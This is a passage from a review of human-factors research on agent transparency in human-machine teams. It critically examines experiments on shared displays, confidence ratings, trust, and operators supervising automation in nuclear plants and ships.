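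Saner and colleagues also warn that many scoring methods give people too much credit because they ignore false beliefs. In their example, a situation has seven relevant facts and a person makes seven statements about it. The account seems complete, but two of the statements are false and two of the relevant facts are missing.

Patel and colleagues used the self-rated SART scale and their own questions about the partner, but did not compare participants' answers with the truth or with the partner's answers. Their game would have suited a direct test of shared awareness, since locks and commands passed through the system and could have supplied many of the correct answers. The experiment is therefore evidence only that shared information makes people feel that they understand each other.

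### What happens in teams of people

Saner and colleagues studied an all-human exercise in which seventeen service members and defence contractors trained to recover missing or captured personnel. The participants worked through five simulated emergencies from separate workstations, and a central team coordinated the others. People shared more awareness with their colleagues the further they were from this hub, although the researchers had expected the opposite.

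It isn't obvious why, but people near the hub may have dealt with so many different matters that they had less in common with any one colleague. The group was small, and nobody assigned people to network positions to test the effect, so their jobs may have mattered more than their distance from the hub. Still, the result counts against assuming that people share a picture of the situation because they are close to where the information comes together.

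Banks and McKeran tested shared displays more directly, with pairs of people running a simulated process plant, some with shared displays and some without. Teams with shared displays performed better if they did not have to question each other to stay aware of the situation. The benefit came when faults arose, because a shared display reduced the need for complicated discussion about what was happening and what to do.

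This fits the finding that better aircrews may talk less. If the log and the locks replaced questions such as "Are you taking the big one?", pairs with the peripheral display should have asked fewer of them. Patel and colleagues could have counted these questions as an easy behavioural check on the students' ratings.

### Agents that show what they have inferred about a person

When a team includes an agent, shared awareness also depends on what the agent has concluded about its human teammates. Lyons's model includes transparency about these conclusions, but most of the displays in the earlier experiments mainly showed information about the agent and its surroundings.

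Amitai, Mirsky and Amir (2025) tested it in an online game in *Gap the (Theory of) Mind*. The participant, called the worker, walked to one of several numbered stations. An agent called the fetcher had to infer which one, collect the matching tool and bring it there. The score was better when this took fewer steps.

The fetcher kept a probability for each station. Whenever the worker moved in the opposite direction from a station, the fetcher multiplied that station's probability by 0.05 and rescaled all the probabilities so they added to 1. Once a station's probability passed 0.95, the fetcher treated that station as the goal. Suppose two stations remain, each with a probability of 0.5. One step away from the second cuts its probability to 0.025, and rescaling raises the first station's to just over 0.95, which is enough for the fetcher to act. A worker who chose a path that ruled out the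 other stations early could therefore save the fetcher time.

Some participants always saw which goals the fetcher still considered possible, some could see them by clicking a button, and some never saw them. Everyone played four scenarios of rising difficulty, three times each. The researchers recruited 313 people and analysed the results of 279.

Seeing the fetcher's inferences made no significant difference to the number of steps (p = 0.965), the time taken (p = 0.928), workload (p = 0.235) or satisfaction (p = 0.11).

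The paper's subtitle nevertheless says that sharing these beliefs "boosts collaboration perception". The evidence is written answers to open questions, which the researchers sorted into themes with ChatGPT and then checked. Of the people who never saw the inferences, 36% expressed confusion about the fetcher's behaviour, while 49% of those who always saw them described deliberately trying to influence it. But 45% of those who could see them on request complained that the fetcher was inefficient or unresponsive.

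These answers suggest that the information changed how some people thought about the game. They are weak evidence that people felt the collaboration was better, because the researchers report no statistical tests of the themes and the satisfaction scale showed no reliable difference. Amitai and colleagues write that sharing goals fosters trust, but they did not measure trust with a questionnaire. They cite two earlier experiments in which people trusted machines more when the machines communicated their intentions, although the human-machine teams performed no better.

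The researchers suggest that the information may have briefly overloaded people at critical moments. A simpler explanation is that the fetcher's movements already showed most of what it had inferred, since it waited while it was unsure and set off towards a toolbox once it had chosen a goal. About 65% of participants remarked that it moved according to the worker's direction.

Showing an agent's inferences seems more useful when they are often wrong. *An analysis of the role of different levels of exchange of explicit information* (San Martin, Kildal and Lazkano, 2025) describes an experiment in which 24 people wore augmented-reality headsets and worked with a robot arm to build a small structure from blocks. When a person looked steadily at one of the blocks the robot held, the system identified it and the robot pushed it closer.

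Each person used three versions:

- **Low:** a sound played when the system had identified a block.
- **Middle:** the headset also named the object the person was looking at and showed a picture of the block it had identified.
- **High:** all of this, but the robot moved only after the person had confirmed the choice by looking at an "accept" button for two seconds.

People worked fastest with the middle version, averaging 11.4 seconds between placing one block and the next, compared with 16.1 seconds with the high version. They also rated their understanding of the situation at 6.7 with the middle version, 6.3 with the high one and 5.3 with the low one.

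The timings suggest why the middle version beat the low one. Once the system had identified a block, people took about the same time to place it in both versions, so the middle version must have saved them time earlier, while they were getting the system to recognise the block they wanted. The recognition software scored 0.72 on a measure that combines false identifications with missed ones, where 1 is perfect. People who hear only a sound have to assume that the system picked the right block, because they can't see when it is wrong and look again.

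In interviews, 17 of the 24 participants said they mistrusted the low version. San Martin and colleagues conclude that transparency built trust, but they did not measure trust on a scale, and the comments do not show whether people trusted the robot more when it was right and less when it was wrong. Many found the high version's confirmation step tiresome for stacking blocks, although 18 thought it would make dangerous work feel safer.

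### A robot that asks questions

An agent can also ask its human teammate what they are doing and why. Supporters of two-way transparency expect this to help both sides understand the task better.

Lakhmani (2019), in *Transparency and Communication Patterns in Human-Robot Teaming*, ran an experiment with 40 people, mostly students. A simulated robot searched a building while the participant watched the street outside and clicked a button to identify each person or vehicle. In two of the four missions, the robot sometimes asked participants to confirm the reasons for their actions, while in the other two it only gave information. Lakhmani also varied whether the screen showed only the robot's own goals, reasons and predictions or also its estimate of the participant's.

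The simulation stopped five times in each mission for ten questions about the situation, so awareness did not depend on self-ratings.

| Measure | Robot only gave information | Robot also asked questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct identifications, out of 28 | 26.9 | 26.5 | 0.02 |
| Missed people or vehicles | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| How likeable the robot seemed, from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 0.05 |
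| How intelligent the robot seemed, from 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| Situation awareness | No significant difference | No significant difference | 0.99 |
| Trust | No significant difference | No significant difference | 0.27 |

People found the robot a little more likeable and intelligent when it asked questions, but they did not trust it reliably more. They also did slightly worse at their own job, with roughly one extra miss in every three missions. This is to be expected, since answering a question takes a person's eyes off the street. The drop in correct identifications occurred only when the screen lacked the robot's estimate of the participant's reasoning. Perhaps the questions made more sense to people who could see what the robot was trying to confirm.

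Showing people what the machine had inferred about them had no significant effect of its own on awareness (p = 0.70), trust (p = 0.10) or performance. It also had little measurable benefit in the fetcher game.

Lakhmani's experiment measured the participants' awareness, trust and performance. However, it did not test whether their answers made the robot's estimates more accurate or its decisions better, which should be the main benefit of two-way exchange. Lakhmani points out that true two-way communication would be continuous, whereas the robot only asked an occasional question. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such questions do not automatically raise trust or awareness, but it provides almost no evidence about what a robot could do with the answers.

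### Volunteering information before anyone asks

Good teammates often pass on information because they expect someone else to need it. In *Assessing Communication and Trust in an AI Teammate in a Dynamic Task Environment*, Bhatti, Demir and colleagues call this "anticipatory pushing" and argue that it should be associated with trust.

In one study, 30 teams flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. Each team had a human navigator, a human photographer and a pilot. An experimenter played the pilot from a script, but the participants believed it was an AI system. Nothing failed in the first mission. In the next four, displays went blank, messages stopped getting through, and at times the pilot misunderstood its teammates or flew to an enemy location while giving deceptive replies. Participants rated their trust in each teammate after the first mission and again after the last.

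When things went wrong, people volunteered more information to each other, and the navigator volunteered more to the machine pilot. But people's trust in the pilot fell, so volunteering information to a machine is clearly not a sign of trusting it. The navigator had information that the pilot needed, and the pilot probably needed more of it when it was failing. The loss of trust was also reasonable, given how the pilot had behaved.

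Bhatti and colleagues report that volunteering information was associated with greater trust between the two humans. The abstract describes trust between humans as rising after the failures, which is inconsistent with the significant fall in the navigator's trust in the photographer reported in the results. Even if the link is real, trust could just as easily lead people to volunteer information as result from it. The missions with failures also always came later, so people had more time to get to know each other.

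The pilot only answered questions, so the experiment cannot show whether people would trust an agent more if it also volunteered information. This question matters for any agent that can speak up unasked, such as one in a workplace chat.

Two studies use factorial surveys, in which people respond to descriptions of situations that researchers vary systematically. *Examining the Role of AI Information-Sharing on Trust in Human-AI Teams* (2025) examines how people perceive and react to different ways an AI teammate might share information. *Modeling perceived information needs in human-AI teams* (2025) compares explanations, offers of backup, facts about the current situation, and reminders that add to the team's memory. Facts about the situation and reminders had the strongest effects on people's attitudes and on how well they thought the team would share its understanding. Explanations, which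 many of the earlier experiments tested, had weaker effects.

*Modeling Perceived Information Needs in Human-AI Teams* reports that much of this effect depended on how people felt about the AI as a teammate. The teams were hypothetical, so participants never had to find time to read a message or discover that one was wrong. Their answers can help researchers decide what kinds of information to test next, but what people say they want from a teammate may not improve their work. The students with the iPads all preferred the mixed display but did not score reliably higher with it.

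## Automated advice with reasons and confidence ratings

Small samples limit much of the earlier evidence, and operators often received only a few wrong recommendations. Shayne Loft and other psychologists at the University of Western Australia have since run a series of experiments with more people and far more decisions per person. They consulted Australia's defence organisation on the design of the displays. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) varied how much explanation came with an agent's advice and whether the advice included a confidence rating.

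Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds in each to choose between two unmanned vehicles. The choice depended on how quickly each vehicle would arrive, how easily others could spot it and how much fuel it would use. Percentages on the screen showed how much each factor mattered for that mission, and conditions such as rain along a route could change a vehicle's scores. An agent called the Recommender used the same figures to propose one vehicle as Plan A. It was right 75% of the time, and students learned after every mission whether it had been right.

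For half the missions, students saw little of the Recommender's reasoning beyond the weight it gave each factor. For the other half, they also saw which vehicle it rated better on each factor and bar charts showing how it calculated the scores. The fuller display included both reasoning and predicted outcomes (SAT levels 2 and 3), so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

In the base-defence task, the agent was wrong only when it lacked a fact that the operator had. The Recommender instead made mistakes with facts that were on the screen, either leaving out a condition or miscalculating its effect. If it leaves out a storm that adds ten minutes to a drone's journey, for example, the drone's bar on the fuller display shows the time without the delay and has no storm symbol above it. A student can catch the error by comparing the chart with the map, but the chart alone appears to support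 choosing the wrong vehicle.

### More good advice accepted, but no more bad advice rejected

| | Sparse display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-use rate | 86% | 91% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 72% | 73% |
| Better vehicle chosen (calculated) | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Workload, from 1 to 10 | 4.5 | 4.2 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

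Every difference in the table was statistically significant except the one in correct rejections (the researchers did not test the calculated row). Students made better decisions with the fuller display, and did so faster and with less effort. But nearly all of the four-point gain came from accepting more good advice. They still accepted more than a quarter of the bad advice, even though the display now showed the evidence against it.

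The researchers also used two measures from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two things apart from how inclined they are to say yes. H is the share of correct recommendations that a person accepts, and F is the share of incorrect recommendations that the person accepts. The function z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

- **Sensitivity:** d′ = z(H) − z(F). It rises as people get better at telling good advice from bad.
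- **Bias:** c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. It becomes more negative as people accept more advice of both kinds.

With the fuller display, average sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15 and bias went from −0.25 to −0.39. Students were better at telling good advice from bad, but they were also more inclined to agree with the advice. Both changes raise the correct-use rate, but they have opposite effects on the correct-rejection rate, which explains why it hardly moved.

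Students had also chosen the better vehicle about 83% of the time in 20 practice missions without the Recommender. So with the sparse display, its advice made them two or three seconds faster per decision but apparently no more accurate.

### What the confidence ratings changed

About half the students also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90% and 60% confident, and the labels were accurate. Showing the labels had no overall effect on accuracy, speed, workload or trust, although the students did pay attention to them.

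| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations that were right | 60% | 90% |
| Correct-use rate | 87% | 91% |
| Correct-rejection rate | 74% | 64% |
| Better vehicle chosen (calculated) | 82% | 88% |

Students accepted more of the Recommender's advice, good and bad, when it was labelled high-confidence. The labels affected how readily students agreed but not how well they told good advice from bad. The two labels appeared equally often, so their effects roughly cancelled out.

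If students had accepted every "highly confident" recommendation without checking, they would have been right 90% of the time, slightly more often than they actually were. The label could therefore have saved effort, and students did decide faster when they saw it. The "somewhat confident" label was less useful than it sounds, because advice that is right 60% of the time is still more likely to be right than the alternative. It is a reason to check a recommendation rather than reject it.

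Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft and low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time. A pilot could therefore do well by rejecting all the low-confidence advice. Confidence ratings help most when low-confidence advice is more likely to be wrong than right.

The researchers hoped that a low rating would send students to the bar charts at the right moments, making the reasons more valuable, but they found no sign of this. Unlike the earlier Army displays, which named a source of uncertainty such as fog, the rating did not give students anything specific to check.

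### How much trust rose

Students trusted the Recommender more with the fuller display (F(1,129) = 7.15, partial eta squared 0.05). The display accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings once stable differences between people are set aside, which is conventionally a little short of a medium-sized effect. Average trust rose by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale but stayed below the midpoint, so students remained somewhat distrustful of the Recommender with either display.

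Among students who saw no confidence labels, trust rose from 2.29 to 2.58 (d = 0.34, or about a third of a standard deviation). If individual changes followed a normal curve, about 63 students in 100 would have trusted the Recommender more with the fuller display and 37 less. Among students who saw the labels, the rise from 2.52 to 2.62 was not significant (p = 0.31). The two rises did not differ significantly (p = 0.20), so we can't conclude that confidence ratings cancel the effect of transparency on trust.

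The Recommender was equally reliable with both displays, so the extra trust did not reflect better advice. To test whether trust follows reliability, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, 2023) gave 193 people an agent that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Average trust was 2.30 in the less reliable agent and 3.14 in the more reliable one (partial eta squared 0.26), a far larger effect than transparency had in the 2024 experiment.

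Transparency had no significant effect on trust here, although the comparison was narrower because even the simpler display showed the agent's final scores. The gap in trust between the good agent and the poor one was about the same with either display, but it should have been wider with the more transparent display if transparency improved calibration.

The fuller display stopped people from rejecting the less reliable agent's good advice, but they still accepted some of the more reliable agent's rare mistakes. With this display, they rejected 76% of the less reliable agent's wrong recommendations but only 65% of the more reliable agent's, probably because they checked the more reliable agent less.

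In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), a similar increase in information did raise trust by more than half a standard deviation, and by about the same amount whether the system recommended a vehicle (d = 0.58) or only displayed information (d = 0.53). People who received no recommendations couldn't have been rating their trust in them, so their ratings must partly reflect what they thought of the charts. Some of the "trust" that transparency produces in this kind of task may therefore be approval of a clear display.

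### Warnings, higher stakes and a choice of display

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes an experiment that tried to correct people's trust in an agent with messages, using the same kind of task. When participants trusted the agent too much or too little, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. Transparency improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust, but the messages did not improve accuracy or add to the benefit of transparency. The advice may have failed because it was general. Someone who already believes they are checking carefully learns little from it about where the agent goes wrong.

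Raising the financial penalty for wrong choices on some missions worked better in Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. Participants could pay to check the agent's advice with a calculator. On these high-risk missions, they checked more often and rejected more of the wrong advice, but they also reported a higher workload.

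Transparency did not make decisions more accurate in this experiment, but it led people to use the calculator less and removed the extra time they otherwise took over high-risk decisions. Loft and colleagues regard this as a benefit, which is reasonable if the display gave people the same information with less effort. But we would also expect people to check less, with no gain in accuracy, if they found the explanations reassuring, and accuracy alone cannot distinguish these two possibilities.

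The effect of higher stakes may not be dependable either. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, varied risk in the same way with 73 students and found no effect on accuracy. They mainly studied letting people choose how much to see. In two experiments, students asked for the fuller display on only 39% and 43% of missions, mostly the ones they found difficult, and about a fifth of the students never asked for it. Having the choice did not improve their decisions. When students had no choice, the fuller display did not significantly improve sensitivity overall, although in the second experiment it did by the last block of missions. People may need practice before they can use the extra information well.

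Because these results disagreed with their earlier ones, the researchers pooled six of the group's experiments. On average, the fuller display raised the correct-use rate, sensitivity and trust, and reduced decision time and workload. It did not raise the correct-rejection rate, and it made people more inclined to agree with the agent. All four of the earlier experiments in the pool showed higher sensitivity, so the pool seems to leave out two less favourable experiments on similar tasks. One is the experiment on risk. The other, published by Bhaskara and colleagues in 2021, found that transparency made people worse at telling good advice from bad.

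The group's missions also stayed the same while students thought about them. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* reports that transparency made no significant difference to any measure of performance in a task where the situation kept changing.

### An agent that helps ships avoid collisions

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) compared explaining an agent before a task with showing its confidence during the task. An agent called Caskade advised psychology students as they steered a simulated ship to avoid a collision. The students had learned a rule of the sea that says to generally turn right and pass behind the other ship. Sometimes a left turn was better, but in an earlier experiment people had often rejected correct advice to turn left.

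In the first of two new experiments, the researchers changed Caskade to weigh the rule alongside safety and efficiency, and told students that it did. The 72 students followed 72% of its correct advice to turn, up from 66% in the earlier experiment. Pharmer and colleagues conclude that explaining the algorithm substantially improved the joint performance of person and agent.

That conclusion is stronger than their evidence:

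- All the students received the explanation. The researchers compared them with people in the earlier experiment, whose agent also used a different algorithm.
- The article gives two figures for how often people in the earlier experiment followed advice to turn left, 48% and 63%. The new figure was 61%, so compliance either rose a good deal or did not rise at all.
- Safety, measured by how far apart the ships passed, improved according to the discussion of the first experiment but not according to the general discussion at the end.
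- Students still followed 68% of the wrong advice, almost as much as of the right advice. This was down from 85% in the earlier experiment, which is encouraging, but each student received only four wrong recommendations.

People may reject good advice less often when they know the agent has already considered their objection. To test this properly, researchers would need to give everyone the same agent but explain it to only half of them.

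The second experiment did have a control group. All 56 students knew what Caskade took into account, but only half also saw its confidence as a percentage. Those who saw the ratings followed 75% of its advice to turn, compared with 72% for those who didn't, and the difference was not significant. The ratings also had no significant effect on safety or on trust, which averaged 7.2 out of 10 with the ratings and 8.1 without.

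The confidence ratings may have been too similar to help. On hard problems Caskade showed 65–69% confidence and was right just under 60% of the time, while on easy ones it showed 75–80% and was always right. A student who took these figures literally would have seen little difference between advice that needed checking and advice that could be accepted at once.

Students also seem to have noticed the difference without the ratings. Across both groups, students followed 81% of the advice on easy problems and 64% on hard ones. The researchers had expected people to rely on the agent more on hard problems. They suggest that students instead learned from feedback that Caskade made more mistakes on these problems, and so trusted it less on them.

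### How well trust ratings predict what people do

After each experiment, students rated how much they had trusted Caskade. The correlation between these ratings and how often they followed its advice was 0.45 in the first experiment. In the second, it was 0.59 for students who saw confidence ratings and 0.67 for those who did not. A correlation of 1 would mean that trust predicted compliance perfectly, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

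Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so trust accounted for about 20%, 35% and 45% of the variation in compliance. If both measures follow a normal curve, a correlation of 0.45 implies that of 100 people with above-average trust, about 65 would also follow the advice more than average, compared with 50 if trust and compliance were unrelated.

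These figures are rough. The students answered only one question directly about trust, and a single question is an imprecise measure, which tends to weaken correlations. But they answered it after the task, so some may have inferred their trust from what they remembered doing, which would strengthen the correlation.

In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) found that the average correlation between people's trust in automation and their dependence on it was "quite low" across a wider set of experiments. Pharmer and colleagues say it was far lower than in their own experiments. They also report that when researchers varied an agent's reliability, trust changed more than twice as much as dependence.

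People can also change how much they depend on an automated agent without changing how much they say they trust it. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, one group's agent became more reliable during the experiment and another group's became less reliable. People came to depend more on the improving agent and less on the worsening one, but their trust ratings did not change. This adjustment was sensible, but a questionnaire alone would not have detected it.

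A study that measures trust only by questionnaire can therefore show that a display changed people's opinion of an agent, but it is a weak basis for predicting what they will do. If a display raises trust by a third of a standard deviation, as in the 2024 experiment, and the correlation between trust and compliance is 0.45, the predicted rise in compliance is only about 0.15 standard deviations. Even this assumes that trust causes compliance, but the correlation may instead arise because people trust an agent when following it has worked well.

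## Licensed operators and ship navigators

The students who worked with the Recommender and Caskade were new to the job, so a fuller display could help them simply by teaching them the task. Professionals already know the task and have their own habits. Only four of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed used people with relevant expertise, and two of those studied car drivers.

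The most informative studies of professionals used a simulated nuclear control room. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed operating crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant rather than one task. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, reports that the Halden Reactor Project in Norway ran its full-scope studies of transparency between 1997 and 2010 and reanalysed them later. The automation is therefore older than the publication date suggests.

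### Making automatic components visible

Much of the automation in a nuclear plant is too simple to count as an agent. The first two experiments dealt with five kinds of device, which Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, define as follows:

- **Interlocks** prevent certain actions when they would be unsafe.
- **Controllers** regulate quantities such as power, temperature and pressure.
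- **Limitations** keep the plant within its normal operating values.
- **Protections** keep it within values that are critical for safety.
- **Programs** switch groups of components on or off in a set order.

Controllers and protection systems can act without an operator's command. When an operator sees a valve close, a controller may have closed it as part of routine operation, a protection system may have closed it, or the valve may be faulty. Each cause calls for a different response.

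*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) cites the Boeing 737 MAX accidents as a case of hidden automation. The aircraft's developers designed an automatic function, MCAS, to work unseen. It behaved as they intended, but it acted on unreliable sensor input, and the pilots could not control it.

The first two nuclear experiments used three methods between them to show operators what the automation was doing. Screens showed automatic activity beside the component concerned, separate displays let operators follow controllers and programs in detail, and operators received verbal messages. The operators ran the plant themselves and dealt with faults as they arose.

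Crews using the more transparent displays responded faster to minor and major upsets. They detected more deviations, such as alarms, and were better at reaching goals such as completing every step of a start-up. They also rated the work as less complex, and the experiments used these ratings to measure workload.

Operators rated their awareness higher only when the system told them why equipment had failed. In the first experiment, the system told them what had failed but not why, and their ratings did not change. In the second, messages that also gave the reason raised ratings compared with messages that gave only the failure or no messages. An invented example is "Feedwater pump 2 has stopped because its oil pressure fell", which suggests what to check next, while "Feedwater pump 2 has stopped" does not.

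These ratings came from SART, so they measure how aware operators felt and may partly repeat the workload result. That overlap can't fully explain the ratings, though, because operators in the first experiment also found the work less complex, but their SART scores did not rise.

### An agent in charge of the whole plant

In the third experiment, an agent carried out the operating procedures and the crew supervised it. Two other accounts of a 2009 Halden study very probably describe the same experiment, because the task and the displays match.

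Jamieson's slides in Johnsen's *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (2011), the proceedings of a Norwegian human-factors forum, describe an agent called Plant Automation that took a plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power. When a problem arose, such as a fault in the steam that seals the turbine, the agent paused and held the plant steady until the operators solved the problem and pressed "Continue".

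The transparent version added two displays. The first divided the start-up into sectors, one for each part of the procedure, so operators could see how far the agent had got. The second showed the agent's current step, its past and planned actions, and any alerts. Without these displays, crews had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings.

The review by van de Merwe and colleagues gives the direction of each effect of greater transparency, but not its size:

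| Outcome | Components made visible (experiments 1 and 2) | Agent running the plant (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting deviations and checking information | Better | Worse |
| Responding to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Reaching goals | Better | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Higher when messages gave causes, otherwise no difference | No difference |

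The top row is the most worrying, because crews who could see what the agent was doing noticed fewer deviations in the plant and verified less of the information in front of them, which are largely what an operator supervising an agent is there to do.

In their abstract, Skraaning and Jamieson list more appropriate trust among the expected benefits of transparency, but they report no result for it. The only finding on trust is in Jamieson's slides, where he writes that "Displays increased trust in automation." He gives no figures and doesn't name the measure. On the same slide, he reports that detection was impaired. He describes this as a comparison between the agent and no agent, whereas the review attributes the decline to the displays.

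The displays may have led crews to trust the agent more while monitoring the plant less well, a risk designers should worry about with reassuring displays. But the evidence is thin, and the extra trust might still have been justified if the agent was highly reliable. Skraaning and colleagues warn against treating transparency mainly as a solution to the problem of trust. They argue that trust has many sources besides information and that transparency should have many effects other than calibrating it.

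The second account of the 2009 study complicates the result for awareness. Eitrheim, Skraaning and others summarize the study in Johnsen's *Fremtidige driftsformer og kontrollsystemer* (2010). Nine three-person crews each worked through eight scenarios of up to 35 minutes. In some scenarios the three operators ran one plant in the traditional way, and in others they ran two, with one operator handling a highly automated plant alone unless the workload became too great.

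Awareness in this study meant noticing meaningful changes in the plant's readings. It was highest when crews ran two plants with the transparent displays, although the interaction between staffing and display was not quite significant (p = 0.051) and explained only about 6% of the variation. The transparent displays may therefore have helped the most stretched crews, an effect that a simple comparison of the two displays would not show.

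Crews performed their tasks worse when they ran two plants. Eitrheim and colleagues suggest that the crews maintained their overview of the plant and the automation at the expense of diagnosing and fixing disturbances. In the convoy experiment, too, the operators who noticed most about their surroundings did not make the best decisions. But the extra work of running two plants could also explain the worse performance, and the analysis of task performance did not compare the displays, so it is not evidence that the displays did harm.

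### Why the benefits may not carry over to an agent

Van de Merwe and colleagues attribute this to limited attention. Crews supervising the agent also had to monitor the plant, and the agent's separate displays may have drawn their eyes away from the plant. In the component experiments, some of the new information about the automation appeared beside equipment that the operators were already watching, so they could read it without looking away from the plant.

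This is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it. The third experiment changed the type of automation, the operators' role and the layout of the information at once. The component experiments also included some separate displays, so separation alone can't explain the difference. To test it, researchers would need to give all crews the same agent and put its information on the plant displays for only half of them.

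Jamieson's slides suggest a deeper reason. He contrasts thinking of automation as a machine with thinking of it as an agent. In the first view, its main fault is that it is opaque, and the remedy is to make it visible. In the second, its main fault is that it is isolated, and the remedy is to make it directable, so that people can change what it does. Greater visibility would then solve only part of the problem.

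The operators' comments fit this view. They generally liked the design and said it gave a good overview and helped them predict what would happen. But they found the strategy unclear when the agent paused, and they wanted more control over it. The experiment did not vary how much control they had, so it could not show whether more control would have restored their performance.

The displays may also have contained the wrong kind of information. In the second experiment, awareness rose when operators learned why something had failed. According to the review, the agent's displays mostly covered what it was doing, had done and would do next. In the SAT model, this is mostly level 1 information, with some level 3 and little level 2.

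Perhaps crews also learned to wait for the agent to pause, since it did some basic monitoring of its own and a pause is a clear sign that something needs attention. That habit would be efficient for problems the agent detects but dangerous for the rest. Skraaning lists failures in which automation does not detect that a component has broken and continues towards its goal. The agent does not pause in such a case, so only an operator who is still checking the plant will catch the fault.

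Jamieson and Skraaning later searched the 2009 data for signs that the crews had lost track of the plant, using awareness and performance scores, video, simulator logs, interviews and the judgement of process experts. They identified 17 probable cases, compared with 127 periods in which the crew had stayed in touch with events. After closer analysis, they concluded that the decline they had expected from such heavy automation had not occurred. But they were looking for extreme cases, so they could have missed a modest fall in checking.

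The 2009 study was also poorly suited to isolating the effect of transparency. It varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty too, and the operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, so some of the trouble might have disappeared with practice. Skraaning and Jamieson therefore urge caution about extending the principle to agents, but they do not claim that transparency doesn't work for agents.

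### Navigators and an autonomous ship

A later experiment with professionals had a better result for an agent. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of a system that steers a ship clear of collisions and groundings. The navigators saw 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex.

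Four levels of transparency differed in how much the system showed of its decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data. In a hypothetical case where another ship is crossing from the right, a sparse display shows only the system's decision to give way and the turn it plans to make. A more detailed display adds that the rules of the sea require giving way, and the next level of detail adds the system's measurements of the other ship's speed and course.

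| Outcome | More transparency | More complex traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Situation awareness | Better | Worse |
| Workload | No increase | Worse |
| Time to understand the system | Longer when it showed its reasoning | Longer |

Complex traffic made things harder for the navigators with every display, but when the system was more transparent, they still understood its reasoning well. This is encouraging because a supervisor most needs to understand the system when the sea is crowded. However, if the questions were about reasons that only the fuller displays showed, the navigators could have answered them by reading the screen. The same problem affected the tests with the squad robot.

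The navigators took longer to understand the system once it showed its reasoning, whereas the students using the Recommender decided faster with the fuller display. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise developers to take care when applying the principle to time-critical work. A navigator might have several minutes to consider a turn in open water but much less time in a narrow channel.

Van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that the experiment found effects on awareness and task performance. The performance effect given in the article's abstract is slower comprehension rather than an improvement. The thesis set out to study awareness, workload and performance, not trust, so it gives no evidence that navigators trusted a more transparent system more, or more appropriately.

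The navigators' results also suggest that transparency can help even when an agent is in charge. Their system made the decisions and planned the manoeuvres, and showing more of its workings improved their awareness. But the navigators only had to interpret its output, while the nuclear crews had to supervise an agent, watch a plant and deal with faults within the same half hour. The navigators' task therefore required them to divide their attention much less.

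The way the researchers designed the displays may have helped too. They first observed and interviewed 11 navigators at work to find out what information they needed, then developed the interface in workshops with five navigators. This makes it more likely that the extra information answers questions a navigator would ask.

### What professional experience changes

None of these experiments gave the same task to professionals and students, so they can't measure what difference experience makes. They do show that transparency is still useful to experienced people. Licensed operators know their plant well and can infer a good deal from its readings, but they still responded faster when the screen showed what the automatic components were doing.

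Being expert at a job also does not make someone expert at supervising an agent that does it. The nuclear crews had years of practice at running a plant but almost none at watching Plant Automation run it. Eitrheim and colleagues cite those years of practice to explain why crews rated their own performance higher with traditional staffing. Experienced crews may therefore adapt to a new role more slowly than their skill would suggest, and a short experiment will cover only the start of that adaptation.

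Professionals are hard to recruit, which limits what researchers can learn from them. The 2009 study compared task performance across only nine crews, so it would usually detect an effect only if the average change was about as large as its variation between crews. When a study this small finds no difference, that is weak evidence that none exists. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, draws on controlled experiments with licensed operators, records of their training and studies of novices, and considers each source to have its own strengths and weaknesses.

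Professionals also seem prone to checking less when an agent explains itself. In another experiment in the review by van de Merwe and colleagues, airline pilots acted as ground staff who had to divert aircraft from unavailable airports. A planner recommended alternatives, which the pilots were supposed to check were valid. They checked less often when the planner was more transparent, much as students with a fuller display used the calculator less. Here too, the explanations may have answered the pilots' questions or merely reassured them.

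## Language-model agents in workplace teams

Some office workers now share their chats and documents with agents built on language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These agents write their own accounts of what they have done and why, whereas researchers decided in advance what RoboLeader and the squad robot would display. To be useful to a team, an agent also has to read what people write to each other.

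### An agent in the team chat

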